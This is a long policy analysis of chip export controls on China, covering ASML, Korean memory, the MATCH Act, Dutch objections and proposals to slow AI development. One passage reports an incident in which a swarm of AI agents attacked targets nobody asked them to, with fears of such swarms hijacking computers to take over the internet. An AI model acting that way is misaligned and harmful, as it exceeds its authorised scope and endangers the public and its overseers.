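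The HBM market is less competitive than it looks because Samsung and SK Hynix, though rivals, both answer to the South Korean government, which could cut off most of the world's supply. South Korea could not stop sales by the third large maker, Micron, which is American. Its position is also likely to weaken as Chinese memory makers improve.

Japanese materials also come from several companies under one government. JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo together dominate the supply of resist, according to ORF America, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers of wafers. Restricting materials has one advantage over restricting machines, because a plant can run the lithography machines it already owns for years but needs fresh resist all the time. But materials production is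 easier to move, as Japanese suppliers showed in 2019, so a Japanese safety control would have to apply to the companies' production abroad.

EUV is the strongest case, but even there other governments besides the Dutch can stop a sale. The machines need the American light source and mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. The Netherlands has also let another government refuse sales before, during the months when ASML's older immersion machines needed an American licence. Dylan suggests that the American rule protected the Dutch from Chinese retaliation, because they could say that Washington was coercing them.

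The argument would therefore matter most after Washington had lifted its own restrictions and only the Dutch licensing requirement could still block a sale. That could well happen if US relations with China improved. The Dutch would then be responsible for the outcome, but they would also be refusing a sale that their main ally had decided to allow.

### A danger line that keeps moving

Critics of the uranium analogy can point out that everyone knows what a nuclear bomb is, but people don't agree on when an AI system becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A government that restricts exports on safety grounds has to tell its companies where the danger begins without knowing this itself.

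Scher and his co-authors reply that ignorance is a reason to set the limit low, since setting it too high could be fatal. They also note that governments have agreed on numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, though nothing special happens at that yield. A treaty needs a limit that both sides can check, but the exact number can be somewhat arbitrary.

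This is a fair answer to the objection that any limit would be arbitrary. It does less to unite governments that disagree about the danger, because a low limit costs exporters more and will look excessive to those that think the risk is small.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much after five years, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. To keep the same level of safety, governments would have to cover weaker chips every year or restrict research as well, as the draft treaty does. Barnett puts the range of estimates at 3 to 60 times a year, and at the upper end export controls would become ineffective very quickly.

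### Civilian uses

Belfield argues that his agreement would leave nearly all chips unrestricted, which matters because chips are in almost everything, while few people have an everyday use for enriched uranium. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of chips finer than 7 nanometres, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Countries that met the standards could still buy even those. The NPT made a similar bargain by promising its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

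The reply works for finished AI chips and fairly well for HBM, which goes largely into them. It is weaker for the machines that the Netherlands and Japan control, because the same machine can make both AI processors and phone processors, and a country that cannot buy EUV machines loses the ability to make either. It could still import phones, so the harm is mostly to its industry, but a government trying to build a chip industry would find it hard to believe that the control was only about catastrophic AI. Importers may also resent a system that allows some countries to have the technology and not others. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to complain about this, and notes that the NPT draws similar complaints.

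### Restricting the United States

American companies build the most capable models, so a neutral rule against dangerous AI would affect them early. Under PauseAI's demand, ASML would have to stop supplying the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC unless TSMC and customers such as Nvidia accepted the moratorium. The US government seems very unlikely to tolerate that from an ally.

Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly avoid this problem by aiming export controls at rogue actors and leaving the superpowers to deter each other, so their controls would do little about an American company that lost control of its own system. Scher and his co-authors say openly that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. In exchange, Americans would get inspections to confirm that China had stopped too. Belfield would let the United States keep buying chips as long as it met the same standards as everyone else.

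Exempting the United States would be simpler but would make the rule much less convincing to others. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that controls aimed at specific states could damage the legitimacy of export controls in general.

The allies are also badly placed to impose a rule on Washington. Dylan argues that a middle power has leverage over a larger country only if the larger country cannot replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cut-off, and could not force the middle power to back down by escalating. ASML meets the first condition, but the other two are doubtful because the company depends on American parts and the Netherlands depends on American protection. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. Casteels adds that Europe accounted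 for less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, so the company could not rely on European customers instead.

An allied safety rule that covered American companies would therefore almost certainly need American consent. Belfield's version has the best chance of getting it, because American developers could keep their supply of chips if they passed inspections and met safety standards.

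## The case for slowing China so that AI development can be paced

Some leaders of American AI companies now want their own industry to slow down, provided that China cannot use the time to overtake it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for both a slowdown and limits on China in a September 2026 essay. If he is right, a government that fears an accident at an American AI company has a reason to keep ASML's chipmaking machines out of China, just as a government that wants to stay ahead of China does.

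### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to align each one (get it to pursue what its developers intend) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He wants this now for two reasons. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

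His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's plan to restrain American AI companies includes export controls because of China. In his essay, he urged Washington to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against chip smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backed three bills in his next essay on pacing, including the MATCH Act. That bill threatens Dutch and Japanese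 toolmakers.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei giving two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. Only the first reason would still apply if relations with Beijing improved and stayed good. It assumes that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, but the incidents Amodei names happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

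### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Some arithmetic shows why, and why slowing China would help. If each country's speed is a fraction of the full American speed, the delay that American companies can afford before China draws level is

delay = lead × (1 − American speed) ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

Scher and colleagues estimate that American companies lead China by about six months. If China moves at full speed, American companies can delay AI development by only six months before China catches up, however much they slow down, because slowing down more lets China catch up sooner. But if American companies go at half speed and export controls hold China to three-quarters speed, the delay doubles to a year. If controls instead hold China to five-eighths speed, the delay reaches two years.

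Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a large cut in Chinese progress, but his most concrete proposal would not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Either delay would fit within a six-month lead without new controls on China.

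Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The controls would then have to hold China to nearly the same pace as the slowed American companies. That seems unlikely, so he concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China.

The arithmetic ignores distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers, which Chinese developers can do with American models. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to limit this too. The more China relies on distillation, the more an American slowdown would also slow China, and the less pacing would depend on export controls.

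Refusing to sell HBM to China can limit its supply of AI chips fairly soon, while refusing to sell it a lithography machine affects only chips that a factory would have made later. If the dangerous period starts within a year, as Amodei fears, withholding South Korean memory could matter more to pacing than withholding new Dutch machines.

### Threatening China to get a deal

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Washington's most obvious way to slow China is to cut its supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

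China would have reason to refuse a pause. If the leader in AI could dominate its rivals militarily, as Amodei believes, then Chinese leaders have the same reason to fear an American lead, and a pause that froze both countries where they stood would make that lead permanent. Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, but China might think it should reject such a freeze.

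Both countries could still gain from a better deal. American companies could slow down for longer than their lead allows. China would face less danger from an American AI system that escaped control, and would avoid the throttling. Whether it accepts depends on what it expects if it refuses:

value of refusing = p × value of racing while throttled + (1 − p) × value of racing freely

where p is the chance that Washington carries out its threat. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China values racing freely at 10 and racing while throttled at 4. It values a deal that lets it catch up at 7, and one that keeps it second at 3. It will then accept the first deal if it thinks the threat is more likely than not to be carried out. It will refuse the second even if it is certain of being throttled, since 3 is less than 4.

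The threat works only if refusing would leave China worse off than agreeing. If Washington will restrict chip exports whether or not China signs, signing brings China no relief from the restrictions. Existing controls can add to American leverage only if Washington might lift them or can credibly threaten to tighten them.

In October 2025 Donald Trump won a trade truce from Xi Jinping without offering American chips. About six weeks later he approved chip sales, apparently getting nothing in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China may reasonably conclude that it can get chips by waiting.

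The United States and China also distrust each other. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when an American visitor to Beijing brought up the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Still, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

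### Controls to keep and controls to trade

Supporters of tight controls on China can agree on what to restrict today while disagreeing about when to stop.

| Proposal | Purpose of slowing China | If China agrees to pace |
|---|---|---|
| American Compass | Keep American dominance in AI | The bans stay |
| Amodei | Protect the lead while American companies pace | Washington cooperates on safety but holds the line on export controls |
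| Goldstein and Salib | Get China to accept a mutual deal | Washington has no need to carry out its threat |
| Lifland | Buy time if negotiations fail | Washington does not resort to the fallback |

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for outright bans on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities. Amodei's position is less clear. In January 2026 remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he justified withholding chips by citing a "critical period" of several years, which suggests the controls could eventually end. But he has not offered to trade them for Chinese restraint.

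Lifland would reverse the order. The United States would first pause AI research and development to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it safely could and look for ways to slow China down.

If a ban is written into law, a president cannot easily drop it in exchange for a trade truce. That makes a threat more credible, but it also makes it harder for a president to promise to lift the ban. The MATCH Act would therefore suit Amodei's plan better than Goldstein and Salib's.

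A sliding limit would be easier to bargain with. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China makes itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. Washington could loosen the limit in stages as China complied with a deal, and tighten it again if China cheated. This is much harder to do with chipmaking machines, which a buyer keeps for years.

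### Whose pacing the allies would pay for

None of the three allies has a company at the frontier of AI. Their exporters would give up Chinese sales so that American developers could take more care. Amodei promises those developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but offers no similar assurance to exporters such as ASML and SK Hynix.

If the plan worked, the allies would be safer too, but that depends on American companies slowing down. If those companies keep going at full speed, controls on China only widen the American lead.

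So far, most of the slowing is voluntary. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, which Lifland estimates would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks if it continued. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), but the White House has since backed outside evaluators in an accord signed by AI companies. A Dutch minister asked to give up sales for the sake of pacing could reasonably want firmer commitments.

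The allies would also have little say. In Amodei's first essay, "the US and other democratic governments" negotiate with authoritarian states, but the second mentions only the United States negotiating with China. Democratic governments have a part in setting the pace at home, and Parekh reports that Amodei intends his legal principles for other countries too. But a Dutch law on frontier developers would have little effect if the Netherlands had none.

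Allies would have more influence over a deal to lift controls than over imposing them. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to stop ASML from shipping a machine, but it cannot use the rule to make the Dutch government grant an export licence. If China wanted lithography machines in exchange for agreeing to pace AI development, the Dutch government would have to agree, and could ask for a seat at the talks. It would not have this leverage if the United States offered only American chips.

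### Whether slowing China would make the race worse

The most common criticism of this position is that treating AI as a race makes it more dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the idea that countries must give up safety rules to beat their rivals. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by cutting safety rules would be brief, while the damage to safety could last. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Amodei, who wants more regulation. But if leads disappear that fast, they won't last long enough to allow a year or two of caution.

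Amodei's supporters can reply that computing power spreads more slowly than software. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's. Export controls protect that advantage, which could last even while the two countries' models perform almost equally well.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could be overtaken anyway, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies may be able to slow down without the United States slowing China, and trying to slow China could start the race that the policy was meant to manage. Bauschard adds that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a "closing window" and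 cites a warning that it might then act against Taiwan. A war there would be much closer to Japan and South Korea than to the continental United States.

China's drive to build its own AI supply chain began long before the American chip controls, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so lifting the controls would not end it. But a country can want to make its own chips without racing to superintelligence. How much the controls add to the danger depends on whether China is already racing, which the allies would have to judge.

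### Safety as a cover for staying ahead

Chinese critics doubt that safety is the real motive, as in the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Some Americans have related doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to promote an agenda that includes export controls and weaker regulation.

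Anthropic also wanted to keep China behind before Amodei called for pacing, so the policy predates this safety argument for it. Its *2028* (2026), published that May, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments and described chips as the most important ingredient.

That does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei's proposals would also restrict his own company. An ally can't settle the question by judging his sincerity. Better evidence would be whether American companies slowed down once the controls had given them room to, and whether Washington would relax the controls if China verifiably slowed down too.

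### What would be left after a deal

If China agreed to pace its AI development and inspectors could confirm it, the argument for slowing China would be much weaker. People who mainly fear a catastrophe would consider that a success. But allied controls justified by this argument might end suddenly, perhaps after Chinese toolmakers had already taken some of the business that allied toolmakers lost.

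Some controls might still help enforce the deal, but they would have to work like those Belfield and Scher propose, which let a country buy chips as long as it keeps its promises.

This position would be harder to defend if relations between the US and China improved without a deal to pace AI development. A careless Chinese developer might still overtake a careful American one, but fewer people would worry about military domination, and Washington would face more pressure to let companies sell chips to China. Allies could then keep their controls on safety grounds only if they believed that American developers were using the extra time to improve safety.

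## The case for each ally setting its own controls

Plans to hold China back and plans to prevent a catastrophe both specify which sales allied governments should refuse. The Dutch government has replied repeatedly in 2026 that each country should decide its own export policy, that officials should judge each application separately, and that a partner may ask for a control but may not impose one. Japan has also kept discretion over its licences.

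This view is about who decides, so it is compatible with very strict controls, such as the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China, and with almost any reason for a control, including AI safety. A Dutch minister who came to fear an AI catastrophe could refuse licences on that ground without waiting for Washington or a treaty, and a less worried successor could start granting them again.

### What the MATCH Act would do

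The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would take much of this decision away from the allies. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026 with members of both parties, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led a Senate version. The original House text works in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at comparable quality. They also list the Chinese plants to cut off.
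2. American diplomats ask each allied supplier to stop selling that equipment anywhere in China, and to stop selling to or servicing the listed plants.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not.
4. The United States applies its own controls to machines from the named countries.

Step 4 relies on the foreign direct product rule and a *de minimis* share of zero. The agencies could also restrict what allied companies may do with American components, such as the light sources in ASML's machines. A company that ignored the rules could lose access to American technology, pay fines or even have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

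Congress has softened the bill since April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in the Foreign Affairs Committee, gave allies more time and officials more discretion.

| | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
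| Sales to listed plants | Refused | Presumed refused |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence needed, and refused | Licence needed |
| Immersion DUV machines | Restricted throughout China | Restricted throughout China |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both versions would accept allied controls with "the same practical effect" as the American rules, so the Dutch could keep their country-neutral wording as long as they refused the sales. The agencies would also look at how an ally handled its licences. Under the substitute, an ally that adopted the controls and later weakened them, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", would face American controls again within 60 days of a finding that it had done so. The Dutch and Japanese governments could no longer loosen their controls quietly by approving more licence applications, which is the freedom they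 most want to keep.

If the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, it will apply until about the end of 2031. Better relations with Beijing during those years would not free the allies to sell, and a president who wanted to let them would need Congress to change the law. For those five years at least, the controls could continue without AI safety as a justification, even if the United States and its allies no longer shared a fear of China.

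AI safety also plays no part in the bill's own reasoning. Its opening findings say that AI is transforming "military affairs and the balance of power", and call for a level playing field between American and allied companies. They do not mention AI-assisted pathogens or loss of control. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar case in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that China could not make its own chips without these machines.

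### Where the bill stands

The committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026. By July its supporters hoped to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks' website. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says his approval was the last one the three bills needed to be added to the defence bill. Faisal describes a version that again gives allies 150 days, but lets ASML service restricted machines in China with Washington's permission.

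Within days the outcome was in doubt again. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Gallego still expects enough support for keeping advanced chip technology from China. A delay would therefore give the allies time to negotiate the bill's scope but would not necessarily end the threat.

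### The Dutch campaign against it

The Dutch government objected in May and June, and much more strongly in November. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, seemed irritated after talks in Washington in June. It was the cabinet's second visit about the bill in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 18 November the foreign ministry called rules that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

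Eight days later, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

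Parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported, and Sjoerdsma arranged another trip to Washington. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

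The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, down from more than a quarter in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk.

Sjoerdsma has warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The House texts would not go quite that far, because they exempt existing plants in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. ASML could still supply a Korean-owned memory plant there, for example. But its Chinese-owned customers would lose access to immersion machines, even for making older chips.

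Much of the Dutch complaint about the bill is about who makes the rule, so the Dutch can object to it while sharing some of Washington's concern about China. Their resistance is therefore little evidence of how they would respond to a warning about AI, but it suggests that they would also resist a safety rule imposed by Washington. A treaty would be easier for the Netherlands to accept, since joining it would be a Dutch decision. Belfield's proposed agreement on secure chips fits this view better than the MIRI draft, which would let China and the United States each veto a Dutch sale.

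### What Japan and South Korea stand to lose

Japan has reason to share the Dutch concern, because the bill could reach Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in the same way as ASML. The first version named several types of tool that America would restrict throughout China regardless of performance, including machines for etching at very low temperatures and for making the vertical connections inside stacked chips. The committee substitute no longer names them, although it still covers many chipmaking tools through existing American control lists. Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* that some restrictions were removed after pushback from allies and American technology companies, but that the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines stayed.

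That gave Japanese toolmakers some relief that ASML did not get. Japan also sees China as a more direct military threat than the Netherlands does, so the bill's purpose should be easier to defend in Tokyo, even if its method is just as unwelcome.

South Korea's interests are more mixed. Its most exposed companies make chips, and the bill's exemption for existing foreign-owned plants would cover the factories Samsung and SK Hynix already have in China, but not new ones. Those factories would still depend on the yearly American licences they already need. The bill would also cut off CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese memory makers that compete with the Korean companies. Seoul could object to the bill in principle and still benefit from it, which makes it harder for the allies to oppose it together.

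### Economic security and indispensability

A government that insists on making its own decisions still needs a reason for each control. Economic security is a reason that does not depend on Washington. It means protecting a country from others that might cut off its supplies, exploit its dependence on them, or acquire the technologies its economy relies on.

Japan's economic security policy has two aims, which the ruling Liberal Democratic Party set out in 2020. "Strategic autonomy" means not relying too heavily on another country for essentials. "Strategic indispensability" means making things other countries cannot do without, so that they hesitate to put pressure on Japan. Japanese photoresist, Korean HBM and Dutch EUV machines all give their countries some of this protection.

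A government that wants its technology to stay indispensable could justify export controls long after the rivalry with China had ended, because any country might copy that technology. But this aim supports only some of today's controls. The government should guard designs, know-how and perhaps the newest machines. It has less reason to stop selling older machines that the buyer cannot copy, since those sales help pay for the next generation and keep the buyer dependent.

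ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reported. Chiu (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, saying that continued allied and American servicing is speeding progress on China's new immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production.

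Both could be right, because a ban gives Chinese toolmakers more customers and government support but takes away foreign equipment and expertise they can learn from. Chiu also argues that existing American rules offer a way to respond, which would weaken the case for a new law.

Even if Dassen is right, his argument matters much more for economic security than for AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies would need ten years to build a good immersion machine if ASML kept selling, and six if it stopped. A ban would end Chinese dependence on ASML four years early, which would be a real loss to the Netherlands. But it would also keep new immersion machines out of Chinese factories for six years. A government that expected AI to become dangerous within that time might think the ban worthwhile, while one concerned with its industry's position in 2040 probably would not.

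Economic security also gives the allies a reason to be wary of the United States. ASML needs American parts, and the MATCH Act would use that dependence to overrule the Dutch government. A country pursuing strategic autonomy would respond by trying to replace those parts. If it succeeded, the United States would find it harder to enforce any future export control, including one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

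### Pax Silica

The allies cooperate with the United States on chips when they can choose the terms. Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, the same month Sjoerdsma was in Washington complaining about the MATCH Act.

The declaration's reasons are economic: secure supply chains, and more trade and investment among trusted partners. It does not mention AI catastrophe, so it shows that the three governments accept a common purpose for their chip industries that does not depend on AI being dangerous. That purpose could last even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

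A country with that purpose would not necessarily keep the export controls. It can secure its own supply of chips while selling machines to almost anyone. Securing supply also usually means building more factories, which gives the world more computing power, while someone worried about losing control of AI might want less.

"Trusted" also has a different meaning here from the one a safety rule would need. A partner earns trust in a supply chain by delivering on time and not using its exports to coerce other countries. It could do both while its AI companies took reckless risks. Belfield's safety checks would apply no matter how reliable a country was as a trading partner.

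Pax Silica could still help people who want safety-based controls. It brings together countries that supply many of the parts of an AI data centre, and their governments could add safety conditions later if they came to agree on the danger. Each government would have to consent, which would suit the Dutch but would also let any one of them block the conditions.

### Whether discretion lets commerce decide

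Supporters of the MATCH Act think the allies have had this discretion for years and have used it to protect sales. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, says gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines. Because these machines need constant servicing, the group thinks the bill could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. Kim says the bill would use diplomacy to build a unified approach with allies and level the competition, according to Manufacturing Dive.

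The criticism fits the eleven months when ASML's older immersion machines needed an American licence but not a Dutch one. Judging applications one by one also makes officials more likely to put commerce first, because the value of each sale is known and a company wants the money, while the harm from approving it is uncertain and spread over many countries. This is a particular problem when the danger grows with the total amount of computing power. If one machine adds 1 percent to a country's output of advanced chips, no single licence looks alarming, but fifty of them raise that output by half. Individual assessment works better when the danger comes from a particular buyer, such as a plant that supplies an army, because officials can refuse that buyer and approve the rest.

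The Dutch government can reply that it has often decided against ASML's commercial interest, most clearly over EUV machines. It is unclear how far it would have gone without American pressure, but it has not simply approved whatever ASML wanted to sell.

Commercial interests also influence Washington's decisions. The United States still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China case by case, as Faisal points out. Congress wants to deny the Dutch that same discretion over lithography machines. The committee substitute also forbids the Commerce Department from giving allies more time if that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A Dutch minister could fairly ask whether a rule with that clause is only about security.

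The allies also argue that controls work better if the governments enforcing them agree with them. American officials cannot easily monitor every repair a Dutch company makes in China or every spare part it ships there, so they need the Dutch government's help. A government that chose a control for its own reasons is more likely to help, and may keep the control after the United States loses interest.

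This reply would be stronger if the allies said publicly what would make them refuse a sale. The Dutch government expects so few applications each year that officials could consider how many machines a country already has, as well as who is buying the next one. Doing so would address part of the accumulation problem and leave the decision in The Hague. Ministers would still have to decide how much computing power is too much and defend that limit to ASML.

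## What moved the Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments

Dutch ministers have told parliament that the Netherlands chose its chip controls independently. American officials who took part in the talks remember pressing the Dutch until they agreed. The difference matters for AI safety because a government that adopted controls out of its own security concerns could add AI safety to those concerns, while one that gave way to American pressure might drop the controls once the pressure ended.

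### What the negotiators remember

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the US-Dutch negotiations of 2022 to 2024 and talking to senior former officials from both governments. The aim was to find out whether control of ASML had given the Dutch any leverage. The officials' answers supported the conclusion that the Netherlands would not have restricted immersion DUV machines on the same timeline without American pressure. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

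Dutch policy towards China had hardened, but it focused on reducing dependence on imports rather than limiting exports. The export controls also threatened both ASML and its suppliers, on which it spent €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union.

Washington offered something in return. The Dutch had long complained that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese factories get by without EUV machines. The American rules of October 2022 restricted those tools first, and Lam Research, an American toolmaker, suffered most. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said allies had asked the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the rules a "down payment". Dylan doubts they were much of a concession, because Washington would not have adopted them unless it expected them to slow Chinese chip production. But the allies did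 ask, and they would probably ask again if the reason for the controls were AI safety. They would find it hard to accept an American request to stop selling machines for fear of a catastrophe if American AI companies faced no limits.

The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to apply. According to Dylan's interviewees, the Biden administration held back mainly because it had promised to repair alliances and valued voluntary cooperation over a quicker result. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, which would have weakened the rule later. Several regretted the delay once they saw how many machines ASML had shipped to China in 2023.

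The Dutch therefore agreed to controls that Washington could have imposed anyway, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they believed. A minister who feared Chinese weapons would have agreed, but so would one who only wanted to keep licensing decisions in The Hague.

The interviews also have limits. Dylan's article previews a longer paper and does not give the number of interviewees. Former American officials may overrate their own influence, and those who wished they had pushed harder already knew about the 2023 shipments when interviewed. The question about timing also doesn't distinguish a government that would have acted two years later from one that would never have acted. Van Veen, who interviewed government officials for a Leiden University thesis on the same pressure, started from a different idea, that ASML strengthens the Netherlands' own power but weakens the power it draws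 from partners. If so, having ASML could make the Dutch more exposed to allied demands, whatever reason the allies give.

### The machines that shipped in 2023

The Dutch government had some discretion over licensing. In September 2023, just after its rule took effect, it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping controlled machines to China through January 2024. Reports cited by Dylan put ASML's shipments to China at 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November, though some of these may have been models that needed no Dutch licence.

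| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of ASML's sales | 14% | 29% |
| China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales | 26% | 45% |

ASML expected Chinese customers to make up almost half its sales in the second half of 2023, according to ThePrint (2024). These customers knew when to stop ordering because they had been advised not to expect licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i from 1 January.

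A government trying to limit how much computing power China could build would have to count machines, because the number of licences gives little idea of the number of machines. When a member of parliament asked how many licences for China the government had granted, the trade minister, Van Leeuwen (2024), replied that there had been a few, and that one licence can cover several shipments. The two models cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), so a single licence could be worth hundreds of millions of euros.

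In November 2023 Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink the same month. The Dutch government then partly revoked a licence. Dylan dates the revocation to January 2024, but ASML announced on 1 January that it had happened "recently", and the licence was for shipments in 2023. Most of the permitted shipments had therefore probably left before the revocation. ASML said the revocation affected only a few Chinese customers.

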